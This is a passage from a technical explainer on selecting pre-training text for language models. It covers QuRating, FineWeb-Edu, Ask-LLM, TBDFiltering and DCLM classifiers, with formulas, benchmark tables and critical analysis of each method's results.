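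None of these tests compares models trained on the selected text. Comparisons may have a smaller advantage in such a test, because a rater trained on whole-number grades can predict 3.4 for one page and 3.6 for another, which breaks many of the ties. For GPT-3.5 in 2024, comparisons were probably the better choice. With a stronger annotator, a developer has to weigh the finer distinctions that comparisons provide against their greater sensitivity to style.

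### From GPT-3.5's answers to a rating

Wettig and colleagues drew 500,000 documents from SlimPajama, a deduplicated mixture of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia, and arranged them in 250,000 pairs. Content filters blocked about 4,000 of these pairs. GPT-3.5 handled long texts badly and tended to choose by position, so the researchers used excerpts of at most 512 tokens, equal in length within each pair. They asked about each criterion in a separate prompt because the judgments got worse when one prompt covered all four.

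QuRating put every pair to GPT-3.5 in both orders and collected 20 answers for each order. The share of answers that chose text B is *p*, the confidence that B is better. A judge that always picks the first text would choose B in half of the answers, giving *p* = 0.5, which means no preference. Repeating the question also helps because a model's verdict on the same pair can vary. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two later OpenAI models to compare the same closely matched answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority.

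Wettig and colleagues then kept only the pairs on which at least three-quarters of the answers agreed. This removed between a quarter and a third of the pairs, depending on the criterion, but far more for some kinds of text. For writing style, only 27% of the pairs of code files remained, apparently because GPT-3.5 could rarely tell which file was more beautifully written.

To turn these comparisons into ratings, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each text a number *s* and assumes that the probability of preferring B to A depends only on the gap between their numbers:

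P(B preferred to A) = σ(*s*_B − *s*_A), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

A gap of 0 means a 50% preference, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding the same constant to every rating leaves these percentages unchanged, so a rating is meaningful only relative to other ratings. The model assumes that preferences are consistent. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by 2. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of ratings can reproduce its choices.

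In the original model, each text has its own number, which a statistician estimates from that text's wins and losses. That wouldn't work here. Each document occurs in only one pair, so nothing would connect the ratings in one pair with those in another. In QuRating, the rater calculates the number from the words of the text instead. Similar texts then get similar ratings, even if GPT-3.5 never compared them. Training adjusts the rater to reduce this loss, averaged over all pairs:

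loss = −*p* ln σ(*s*_B − *s*_A) − (1 − *p*) ln σ(*s*_A − *s*_B)

The slope of this loss with respect to the gap *s*_B − *s*_A is σ(*s*_B − *s*_A) − *p*, the rater's predicted probability that GPT-3.5 chooses B minus the fraction of the time it did. If the rater predicts 70% and GPT-3.5 chose B 90% of the time, the slope is negative, so training increases the gap. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals *p*, which for *p* = 90% requires a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2.

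The rater is a version of Sheared-Llama, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters made by cutting down Llama 2. Wettig and colleagues added a small output layer, or head, for each of the four criteria, so a single pass over a text produces all four ratings. This shared model was as accurate as four separate ones. Starting from a trained language model mattered more. On held-out pairs, the rater matched GPT-3.5's judgments 93.5% to 95.1% of the time, while the same network with random starting parameters matched them 85% to 88% of the time. These figures leave out the hard cases, because the held-out set included only pairs on which GPT-3.5 had been confident.

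*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) is a cheaper version of QuRating that used GPT-4.1-mini to judge educational web pages on criteria such as factual accuracy and lesson structure. It read the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" instead of collecting repeated answers. In a test on 500 samples, this gave nearly the same preferences with a twentieth of the calls. The rater's loss on held-out judgments fell from 0.307 with 20,000 pairs to 0.245 with 200,000, but only to 0.244 with 400,000, so QuRating's 250,000 pairs were probably enough. Replacing Sheared-Llama with a larger rater, a 4-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family, raised average accuracy from 89.5% to 91.7%.

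### Sampling with a temperature

Wettig and colleagues ran their rater over a pool of 260 billion tokens from SlimPajama, averaging the ratings of consecutive excerpts within each document. The simplest way to use the ratings is top-k selection, but this can fill the training set with the same few kinds of text. They preferred to draw documents at random, without replacement, with chances that rise with the rating:

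probability of drawing document *d* ∝ exp(*s*_d / τ)

Here τ is the temperature. As it approaches zero, the method becomes top-k selection, which keeps only the highest-rated documents. At very high temperatures, the ratings stop mattering and the method becomes uniform sampling. A developer can draw the sample by dividing each document's rating by τ, adding random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and keeping the documents with the highest totals.

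Before sampling, QuRating rescaled the ratings on each criterion to a standard deviation of 1, so that a given temperature has a comparable effect on all four. A document rated two standard deviations above another is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to be drawn next at temperature 1, and e (about 2.7) times as likely at temperature 2.

Even at these odds, the training set leaves out most of the best documents. The experiments used 30 billion of the pool's 260 billion tokens, or 11.5%. If the ratings follow a bell curve, each method keeps the following share of documents.

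| Document's rating | Top-k | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above average | 100% | 45% | 26% | 12% |
| Average | 0% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Two standard deviations below average | 0% | 1% | 4% | 12% |

Sampling at temperature 2, which gave the best results overall, therefore favors excellent documents only mildly. It keeps about a quarter of them and still includes some terrible ones.

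### The link to reward-weighted training

The exponential formula also has a theoretical justification. Ordinary pre-training maximises the average log-probability the model gives to documents in the pool. If a developer draws each document with a chance proportional to exp(*s*/τ), training instead maximises a weighted average in which highly rated documents count for more. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this reward-weighted regression, because the learner imitates examples in proportion to the exponential of the reward they earned.

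The same formula turns up in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a later training stage in which developers reward a chatbot for answers that people prefer. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best possible solution is known exactly:

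*p*\*(*d*) ∝ *p*_pool(*d*) · exp(*s*_d / τ)

Here *p*_pool is the distribution learned from the whole pool and *p*\* is the distribution after RLHF. QuRating also samples documents from *p*\*. In principle, training on the selected text therefore leads to the same model as training on everything and then using RLHF to make the model write highly rated documents. In both cases, the temperature controls how far *p*\* can move from *p*_pool.

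The match is only approximate, because it requires a very large pool and because sampling without replacement weakens the weighting somewhat, since even the best document can enter the training set only once. Wettig and colleagues also had a different aim from RLHF. They wanted a model to learn skills and knowledge from good documents, which it might not do just by learning to write like them. The theory explains what the temperature does, but experiments are needed to find out whether a criterion is worth selecting for.

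### What the experiments found

For each selection, Wettig and colleagues trained a new 1.3-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens. They kept every source's share of the pool fixed, so web pages competed only with other web pages and not with Wikipedia. They tested the models on ten tasks: five on reading comprehension (including both ARC sets), three on common sense and two on world knowledge. Most prompts included a few solved examples. They also measured perplexity on held-out text from SlimPajama.

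| Criterion | Selection | Perplexity (lower is better) | Average over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Uniform | 8.96 | 44.9 |
| None | Uniform, 50% more data | 8.46 | 46.8 |
| Writing style | Top-k | 10.53 | 43.4 |
| Writing style | Temperature 2 | 8.90 | 45.0 |
| Facts and trivia | Top-k | 10.56 | 45.8 |
| Facts and trivia | Temperature 2 | 8.91 | 46.2 |
| Educational value | Top-k | 10.59 | 46.7 |
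| Educational value | Temperature 2 | 8.91 | 46.7 |
| Required expertise | Top-k | 11.54 | 43.9 |
| Required expertise | Temperature 2 | 8.93 | 46.0 |
| Mix of all four | Temperature 2 | 8.90 | 45.7 |

Educational value was the best criterion. At temperature 2 it improved on uniform sampling in all ten tasks, and its average score nearly matched that of a model trained on 45 billion uniformly sampled tokens. Wettig and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 10,000 conversations and had GPT-4 compare their answers. The educational-value model won 57.3% of its comparisons with the uniform-sampling model, and no other criterion gave a clear win. As a control, they trained a model on the documents with the *lowest* educational value, and the average score fell to 40.3, so the rating measures something that matters for these tasks.

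The older methods scored below uniform sampling. DSIR, which selects text that resembles a target distribution, averaged 42.9 with Wikipedia as the target and 43.8 with books. Keeping the text with the lowest perplexity averaged 41.7, the worst result of any method except deliberately choosing low-rated text.

The 1.8-point gain calls for some caution because it rests on one training run per selection. Several of the tasks were also too hard for models of this size. The uniform model scored 25.7% on MMLU and 24.1% on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Guessing gives 25% on both, so changes on these two tasks may be little more than luck. The gains on science questions are more convincing, and accuracy on the easier ARC set rose from 57.5% to 60.7%. When Chen and colleagues reused the method on another pool, it did worse than both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM.

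The comparison with 50% more data also leaves out the computation needed for the ratings. Rating the pool took 520 hours of processing time on Nvidia's H100 chips, while training on 30 billion tokens took 200. Training on another 15 billion tokens would therefore have taken about 100 hours, a fifth of the time needed for the ratings. For a single small model, skipping QuRating and training for longer would have used less computation. The ratings are worthwhile when developers reuse them for many models, or train a much larger model for which 50% more training would take a lot of computation.

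### Why top-k selection hurts perplexity

On every criterion, top-k selection raised perplexity by at least 1.5, while sampling at temperature 2 lowered it slightly. The held-out text was an ordinary sample of SlimPajama, so it contained many documents of the kinds that top-k selection leaves out. Choosing the *lowest*-rated documents raised perplexity by a similar amount, to between 10.9 and 11.3, so the increase comes from selecting too narrow a range of documents, at either end of the scale.

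Top-k selection on the facts and trivia criterion more than tripled perplexity on Wikipedia, from 9.46 to 32.15, although one would expect a filter for facts to suit an encyclopaedia. The likely reason is that SlimPajama contains Wikipedia articles in many languages and the rater scored English text higher, even though the prompt told GPT-3.5 to ignore language. Top-k selection probably removed most of the text in other languages, so the model never learned to predict it.

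When texts were selected for educational value, top-k selection and sampling at temperature 2 produced the same average benchmark score, but their scores on individual benchmarks differed. Top-k selection raised the score on the easier ARC set by 9.1 points, nearly three times as much as sampling did, but lowered the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, by 2.2 points. When texts were selected for required expertise, top-k selection lowered the PIQA score by 10.8 points, presumably because technical papers and patents rarely describe everyday physical tasks. A developer who cares mainly about school science might reasonably choose top-k selection, while sampling is safer for a general-purpose model.

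### Why better perplexity did not mean better scores

The writing-style model had a perplexity of 8.90 and gained 0.1 points over uniform sampling. The educational-value model had nearly the same perplexity (8.91) but gained 1.8 points. Its top-k version gained just as much, with a far worse perplexity of 10.59. Across all the models, Wettig and colleagues found no clear relationship between perplexity and task scores.

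Larger models and longer training usually improve both at once, but they leave the training data unchanged, so the model gets better at predicting every kind of text. Selecting for writing style changes the data. It helped most with books, where perplexity fell from 12.04 to 11.70, but none of the ten tasks depends much on predicting the next sentence of a novel.

Later studies support this explanation. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) varied the training data, model design and training settings separately, and found that the data strongly affects how validation loss relates to loss on benchmarks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the resulting rule that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that measuring perplexity on code instead of web pages reversed which of two training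 sets looked better for a question-answering task. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide for data selection in particular, because the data is the one thing that changes.

### Why the mix lost to one criterion

To combine the criteria, Wettig and colleagues merged the four selections made at temperature 2, removed duplicates and drew 30 billion tokens at random from the result. The mix averaged 45.7, better than uniform sampling but a point below educational value alone. They suggest that writing style, the weakest criterion, lowered the average, since a quarter of the data was selected for it.

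That can only be part of the reason, because the four separate models average 46.0, slightly more than the mix scored. Without writing style, the other three average 46.3, still less than educational value alone. The criteria were meant to complement one another, but combining them did not help on these tasks.

Some of the criteria may have worked against each other. Selecting documents that require little expertise, or that contain few facts, slightly improved results on all three common-sense tasks, so text selected for high expertise may cancel some of the benefit of the other text.

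How the selections were mixed also matters. A document could enter the merged set by rating highly on just one criterion, so a beautifully written page with nothing to teach could qualify as easily as a clear but clumsily written lesson. Wettig and colleagues did not try requiring high ratings on several criteria at once, or giving educational value more weight. Their result is evidence against mixing four selections in equal parts, and they expected others to find better ways to combine the ratings.

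### Ordering the data by difficulty

Ratings can also determine the order of the training data, which researchers call a curriculum. Sampling without replacement produces such an order because highly rated documents tend to be drawn early. Reversing the order puts them at the end of training. A curriculum could be useful to a developer who has enough computation to train on the whole pool and doesn't want to discard any of it.

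Wettig and colleagues tested this on the 30 billion uniformly sampled tokens, ordering them by required expertise at temperature 2 so that difficulty changed gradually and with some randomness. Going from easy to difficult text raised the task average from 44.9 to 45.5, and the reverse order raised it to 45.4. Only the easy-to-difficult order improved perplexity, and it did so slightly, from 8.96 to 8.92.

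The usual argument for a curriculum is that a learner should master simple material first. If that explained the result here, the reverse order should have done worse than a random one, but it did almost as well as the easy-to-difficult order. The easy-to-difficult model gained 2.1 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while the other lost 2.3. Each order was run only once, so gains of half a point could be normal variation between training runs.

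## FineWeb-Edu: scoring each page for educational value

FineWeb-Edu is a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens that Hugging Face selected from the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb and released in 2024. QuRating's annotator model compared texts in pairs, whereas FineWeb-Edu's scored one page at a time from 0 to 5. Meta and Microsoft had already used similar filters for Llama 3 and phi-3, but neither company published its filter or the filtered text. Penedo and colleagues released the prompt, scores, rater and dataset, and developers still reuse the method. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), for example, describes a German dataset made with the same prompt and cut-off.

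The pipeline has three steps.

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, scored 460,000 random pages from a single 2024 snapshot of the crawl.
2. An existing embedding model, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, turned each page into a list of numbers. Penedo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts Llama's score from this list. They used 410,000 pages for training and held back 50,000 for testing.
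3. They ran this rater over all of FineWeb, rounded each rating to a whole number and kept the pages with a 3 or higher.

Hugging Face also tried two Mistral models as annotators, and a jury that pooled their scores with Llama 3's. Llama 3 alone gave the most reliable results, according to *FineWeb*, the project's online report.

### The five points

The prompt lists five conditions, and Llama adds a point for each one a page meets. Llama writes a justification of up to 100 words before giving the total. The table applies the conditions to an invented page from a bicycle shop. The page explains why low gears make hills easier and calculates that a 48-tooth front gear and a 16-tooth rear gear turn the wheel three times per turn of the pedals. It ends with a list of this week's discounts.

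| Point | Condition | The bicycle page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements | Yes, it explains gears |
| 2 | Covers some material relevant to education, though perhaps superficially or in a disorganised way | Yes, it works through an example |
| 3 | Is coherent, suits teaching and introduces key concepts from school curricula, perhaps with gaps or some irrelevant material | Yes, schools teach ratios and simple machines |
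| 4 | Resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial, with substantial content such as exercises, little irrelevant material and nothing too advanced for grade school | No, it is short, has no exercises and ends with discounts |
| 5 | Is outstanding for teaching young pupils: thorough, easy to follow and free of anything complex or off the subject | No |

The page scores 3, so it stays in the dataset. If the shop had written only that low gears are good for hills, the page would probably have scored 1 or 2, and the filter would have removed it.

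Penedo and colleagues tested several prompt formats and found that this additive scale worked best. They explain that it lets the model consider each condition in turn and build up the score, while an ordinary rating scale makes it fit the page into one of several fixed categories. They don't give results for the formats they rejected. The five conditions are also less separate than you would expect from an additive scale, and in effect they describe five levels of quality. The second, for example, describes a superficial or disorganised page, so a well-organised lesson earns that point only by being better than the description.

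The school level is meant to keep Llama from giving high scores to highly technical pages, such as abstracts from the research-paper site arXiv, which contain a lot of knowledge but explain little of it. The fourth and fifth points therefore require material that a grade-school pupil could follow. The third point explicitly allows concepts too complex for grade school, so a clear university lecture can still score 3 and pass.

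This seems to have kept enough advanced material. Despite the school-level prompt, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted arXiv papers better than one trained on FineWeb (a perplexity of 23.4 compared with 32.3).

### How closely the rater follows Llama

The rater calculates

rating = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

where the *x* values are the numbers from the embedding model and training sets only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Penedo and colleagues left the embedding model itself unchanged. This makes training cheap, but the rater can use only those features of a page that the embedding model already captures.

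They report an F1 score of 82% for the rater. F1 combines precision *P*, the fraction of kept pages that belong in the dataset, with recall *R*, the fraction of pages belonging in the dataset that the rater keeps:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here a page "belongs" if Llama scored it 3 or higher, so the 82% measures agreement with Llama rather than with human judges.

The 82% figure also overstates how well the rater agrees with Llama on which pages to keep. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, the page that documents the rater, compares the rater's scores with Llama's on 46,867 held-out pages. Llama scored 4,339 of these pages at 3 or higher. The rater kept 2,679 of them, along with 834 pages that Llama had scored lower. Its precision is therefore 76%, its recall 62% and its F1 68%. For the rejected pages, which are the large majority and easier to get right, F1 is 97%. The two F1 scores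 average 83%, so the published 82% is probably an average of this kind.

| Llama's score | Share of held-out pages | Share of these that the rater keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0% |
| 1 | 57% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 22% | 7% |
| 3 | 7% | 55% |
| 4 | 2% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 86% |

Most of the errors are small. The rater almost never keeps a page that Llama scored 0 or 1, but it rejects nearly half of the pages that Llama scored exactly 3. Llama gave 125 of the 46,867 pages a 5, but the rater predicts a 5 for only three. A regression trained on so few top scores tends to predict scores closer to the middle. This does little harm with a cut-off of 3, because most of the best pages still pass.

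Llama also gives higher scores than people do. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes a test in which three people scored each of 100 pages using the same prompt. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer version of the annotator. The sample contained equal numbers of pages at each of the model's scores, so its share of high-scoring pages was far larger than the web's. Some of those pages probably scored high because of an error by Llama, and any second judge would tend to score them lower. The gap may therefore be smaller on ordinary web pages, but many pages that only just reach 3 with Llama would probably score below 3 if people applied the prompt.

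*Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) used human scores to select a model for judging text in many languages. Each of 511 pages was scored by three people who had been trained to use the FineWeb-Edu prompt as guidelines.

### Results on benchmarks

To test the filter, Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each of several datasets. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of unfiltered FineWeb raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%. On MMLU, the model's lead over guessing grew from 8 points to 12. They shortened large benchmarks to 1,000 questions, which leaves each score with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 11-point gain on ARC is far too large to be due to chance.

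The model also learned school knowledge from less data. It reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, slightly more than the FineWeb model achieved after 350 billion. A model trained on Matrix, the second-best open dataset on this benchmark, needed about 300 billion tokens to reach a similar score.

OpenBookQA scores also improved. The gains were mostly on tests of school knowledge, and the average across all benchmarks rose by only about 2%.

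### Why the cut-off is 3

Penedo and colleagues chose the cut-off score by training small models on pages filtered at different cut-offs. A cut-off above 3 improved results on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks but clearly lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA. A cut-off of 3 gave the best average, though Hugging Face reports that HellaSwag results still fell slightly in the 350-billion-token run.

The everyday knowledge that these two benchmarks test appears in hobby forums, household tips and personal stories, which rarely resemble a textbook chapter. QuRating's top-k selection for educational value similarly hurt performance on PIQA. The FineWeb-Edu model was also worse at predicting ordinary web text, with a perplexity of 18.3 on a sample of Common Crawl, compared with 14.5 for the FineWeb model.

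The cut-off of 3 is therefore a compromise between benchmarks and does not follow from the prompt. A developer who cared only about science questions would have set it higher. A cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many as a cut-off of 3. Models trained on this larger selection also did well, so Hugging Face released it as a second dataset. On the rater's page, Hugging Face recommends 3 partly because the rater may favour academic-looking text when it gives higher ratings.

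### Ask-LLM: the probability of a yes

FineWeb-Edu's annotator has only six scores to choose from. Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, got a finer score from a yes-or-no question. In their method, Ask-LLM, the researchers give a model a text and ask whether the text contains an informative signal for pre-training a large language model. The prompt defines informative text as well formatted, with some usable knowledge of the world and no harmful content. The score is the probability the model assigns to "yes" as its next token.

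A single call can therefore distinguish a text at 0.62 from one at 0.67, whereas QuRating had to repeat each question to measure its annotator's confidence.

In Ask-LLM, Sachdeva and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had the judging model score every document in the C4 dataset instead of training a separate rater to do it. This was practical because they used Flan-T5, a family of fairly small models that Google had trained to follow instructions. The smallest has 60 million parameters, fewer than FineWeb-Edu's rater. They kept the highest-scoring documents, between 10% and 80% of C4, and trained new models of up to 800 million parameters on them. They trained each model on 524 billion tokens in total, counting repeats, so a model trained on a fifth of C4 went through its data about 14 times.

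To summarise results on 111 tasks, Sachdeva and colleagues took the gap between a model trained on all of C4 and the next-larger model trained on the same data, and calculated how much of it a selection closed. A negative number means the selection did worse than all of C4. The question-answering and MMLU scores below were measured after a further stage of instruction training.

| Data for the 800-million-parameter model | Gap closed | Question answering | MMLU |
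|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 0% | 73.0 | 40.7 |
| A random 20% | −6.5% | 70.1 | 43.3 |
| 20% chosen by perplexity | −32.7% | 69.0 | 38.1 |
| 20% chosen by Ask-LLM | 33.0% | 77.1 | 43.6 |

Ask-LLM's improvement on MMLU is misleading, because a random fifth of the data produced nearly the same score. The question-answering result is better evidence, since random selection lowered that score and Ask-LLM raised it by 4 points. For the smaller, 60-million-parameter model, Ask-LLM closed only 4.2% of the gap.

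Ask-LLM's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity. The perplexity filter accepted lists of questions without answers and pages that repeated the same phrase. It rejected a detailed page about an art installation in Manchester, probably because of its unusual vocabulary. Ask-LLM rated all of these more accurately. Even the smallest Flan-T5 model selected better data than any of the perplexity filters, although larger scoring models became more useful as the size of the model being trained increased.

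Ask-LLM's weakness is that the judging model can't directly observe which texts help another model learn, so its answer depends on what it has learned about good training data. FineWeb-Edu's conditions at least describe something the annotator can look for on the page.

### TBDFiltering: querying the annotator where it is uncertain

Many of the 460,000 annotations behind FineWeb-Edu went to pages that were clearly not educational. Llama gave more than two-thirds of the held-out pages a 0 or a 1. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rater with clusters of similar text and concentrates the annotator's work on the parts of the pool where quality is in doubt.

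1. Divide long documents into chunks of at most 2,048 tokens. An embedding model turns each chunk into 768 numbers, so that chunks with similar content lie close together.
2. Join neighbouring chunks into clusters, then neighbouring clusters into larger ones, and so on. This produces a tree with six levels.
3. Start with the largest cluster. Draw 100 chunks from it at random, have the annotator score each from 0 to 5, and divide the average by 5.
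4. If the result is above an upper limit, keep the whole cluster, including all the chunks the annotator has not read. If it is below a lower limit, discard the whole cluster. Otherwise, divide the cluster into its parts and repeat step 3 for each of them.

A cluster of a million casino advertisements therefore needs only 100 calls to the annotator, while a cluster of travel pages that mixes good guides with hotel offers needs more because the method has to divide it.

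Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved a guarantee for a simple version of this procedure. Suppose that the lower limit is α, that the annotator scores *N* chunks per cluster, and that the search ends with *K* clusters. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average quality of the discarded text ≤ α + √( ln(1.3*K*/δ) / *N* )

and the number of calls is at most 2*KN*. The cost depends on how many clusters the search needs, so a pool of any size is cheap if it divides into a few clusters of uniform quality.

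The guarantee is loose at realistic settings. With 100 chunks per cluster, 1,000 clusters and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Busa-Fekete and colleagues used a less cautious statistical interval in practice, so the evidence for the method comes from their experiments.

They did find that clusters were more uniform than random samples of the pool, and became more so further down the tree. In their experiments, the annotator read less than 10% of the chunks. But their version of FineWeb has 5.85 billion documents, so reading 10% would still take nearly 600 million calls, over a thousand times the number of Llama calls used for FineWeb-Edu.

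Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. They drew the text from FineWeb, C4 and the Pile, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the annotator with two prompts, FineWeb-Edu's and a general one that gives 40% of the weight to language, 40% to knowledge and 20% to safety and reliability. These are the results for the largest model on FineWeb.

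| Selection | HellaSwag | ARC | PIQA | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 71.1 | 37.9 | 78.4 | 48.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu's rater | 68.6 | 48.5 | 78.2 | 50.2 |
| TBDFiltering, FineWeb-Edu prompt | 70.7 | 47.3 | 79.6 | 50.8 |
| TBDFiltering, general prompt | 72.5 | 45.5 | 79.7 | 50.8 |

Across all pools and model sizes, TBDFiltering with the FineWeb-Edu prompt improved scores by an average of 4.4% relative to no filtering. FineWeb-Edu's rater improved them by 1.3%, and nearly all of that gain came from ARC.

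Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this comparison inconclusive because the two methods used different annotators. Gemini 2.5 Flash is newer than Llama 3, and its better judgments could account for the whole difference. A fair test would train a FineWeb-Edu-style rater on Gemini's scores. Part of TBDFiltering's advantage also comes from MMLU and OpenBookQA, where most of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

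The comparison of the two prompts is better controlled because the annotator and the clustering method stayed the same. In the table, switching from the educational prompt to the general one raised HellaSwag by 1.8 points and lowered ARC by 1.8. Average scores over all the runs moved in the same directions. The general prompt describes children's stories and informative product descriptions as valuable, and these contain everyday knowledge that FineWeb-Edu's conditions leave out. Developers can therefore shift the balance between school knowledge and common sense by rewording the prompt as well as by moving the cut-off.

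### What a score of 3 means

FineWeb-Edu's prompt defines what each score means, regardless of what else is in the pool. A score of 3, for example, is for a page that is coherent, suits teaching and introduces concepts from school curricula. A developer can therefore apply the same cut-off to next month's crawl and keep more or less text depending on how much of it qualifies.

QuRating's pairwise ratings have no such reference point, so a page rated well above another could still be spam, and the top tenth of a terrible pool may still be bad. A developer who wants a minimum standard has to read pages at various ratings and decide where acceptable text begins. Ask-LLM's probabilities shift with the judging model and the wording of the question, so 0.5 is not a reliable cutoff, though it looks like a natural one. Sachdeva and colleagues used only the order of the scores.

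The meaning of a 3 depends on which model assigns the scores. Busa-Fekete and colleagues gave Gemini the FineWeb-Edu prompt, looked at the distribution of its scores, and set their limits at 0.5 and 1 out of 5, so a cluster with an average score of 1 was good enough to keep. An average over a mixed cluster isn't directly comparable with the score of a single page, but the difference from the cut-off of 3 used with Llama is large. *Repetition over Diversity* kept the cut-off at 3 for its German dataset and used Llama 3.3 as the annotator. It also tested models from Alibaba and Google, but these judged less well on average and produced a worse spread of scores. A developer who changes the annotator can keep the wording of the scale, but needs new training runs to find out which cut-off works.

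## DCLM and benchmark matching: learning quality from examples

A reference-based classifier, like OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, needs examples of good text instead of a written criterion. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used the same method but took its examples from chatbot training data and popular explanations on Reddit. DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is a shared test for data selection. Participants start from the same crawl of 240 trillion tokens and train models with the same settings, so differences in the results should come from the choice of text.

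### How DCLM's classifier works

1. Li and colleagues applied RefinedWeb's rules to the pool and removed duplicates.
2. They collected 200,000 reference texts. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers for training chatbots. The rest came from ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each ELI5 example consists of a question and its highest-voted answer, and the answer needed a score of at least 5.
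3. They trained a classifier to distinguish these texts from 200,000 random pages of the rule-filtered crawl.
4. They scored every remaining document and kept the top 10%.

This produced DCLM-Baseline, a dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens. Earlier steps removed most of the crawl before the classifier ran. When Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied the same steps to a sample of the pool, the rules alone left 13% of the tokens and the full pipeline left 2.1%. Their paper, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argues that very large models may eventually do best with no filter at all.

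The classifier is a fastText model, far simpler than the raters behind QuRating and FineWeb-Edu. It has a list of numbers for each word and each pair of adjacent words, averages these lists over the document, and calculates a probability from the average. It can't follow an argument or check whether an explanation makes sense, but it takes little compute and doesn't need a graphics chip. *MiniCPM4* (2025) estimates that fastText can process 15 trillion tokens in under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 processors, compared with the 6,000 hours on graphics chips that FineWeb-Edu's rater needed.

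Language models influenced DCLM-Baseline indirectly. None judged any of its web pages, but GPT-4 wrote much of OpenHermes, so the classifier trained on it learned partly from GPT-4's style and word choice.

### Which examples work best

Li and colleagues compared several reference sets by training models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. One of these sets, OpenWebText2, contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Their main score averages 22 tasks and is rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

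| Reference texts | Documents kept | Score on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText2, as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |
| No classifier | 100% | 38.3 | 25.4% |

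The last row comes from a separate comparison with the same training settings. It suggests that the traditional reference sets were worse than using no classifier, so the method depends heavily on its examples. ELI5's success is more likely due to the form of its text than to approval by Reddit users, since OpenWebText2 also relied on their votes and did worst. OpenHermes and ELI5 both consist of questions or requests followed by direct answers, much like the benchmarks.

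Most of the MMLU scores in the table are close to the 25% expected from guessing. With a higher learning rate, which suited these models better, the classifier raised MMLU from 25.5% to 38.3% and the 22-task score from 39.7 to 44.1. Li and colleagues say they couldn't properly measure the variation between training runs, but gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

DCLM also compared fastText with other filters on smaller models with 1.4 billion parameters. FastText scored 30.2, a perplexity filter 29.0, Ask-LLM 28.6 and no filter 27.5. Keeping pages from websites with many incoming links, as measured by PageRank, lowered the score to 26.1.

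A filter that selects text with questions and answers might pick up copies of the tests. To check this, Li and colleagues removed passages that contained an MMLU question and one of its answer options, then trained again. The MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. Removing HellaSwag questions in the same way didn't lower the HellaSwag score. This rules out exact copies as the main cause of the scores, but not reworded copies.

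### The ratio behind the score

Suppose the classifier were perfect. Let *p*_ref(*x*) be the probability of a text *x* among the reference texts and *p*_pool(*x*) its probability in the pool. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both, its estimate that *x* is a reference text is

P(reference | *x*) = *p*_ref(*x*) / (*p*_ref(*x*) + *p*_pool(*x*))

Dividing this by the probability of the opposite, 1 − P, and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds:

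log-odds = ln(*p*_ref(*x*) / *p*_pool(*x*)) = ln *p*_ref(*x*) − ln *p*_pool(*x*)

Unequal numbers of examples would add a constant to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A text can therefore get a high score by being common among the references or by being rare in the pool. Here is an invented example with three kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Share of references | Share of pool | Ratio |
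|---|---|---|---|
| Worked explanations | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Casual advice | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Everything else | 30% | 79% | 0.4 |

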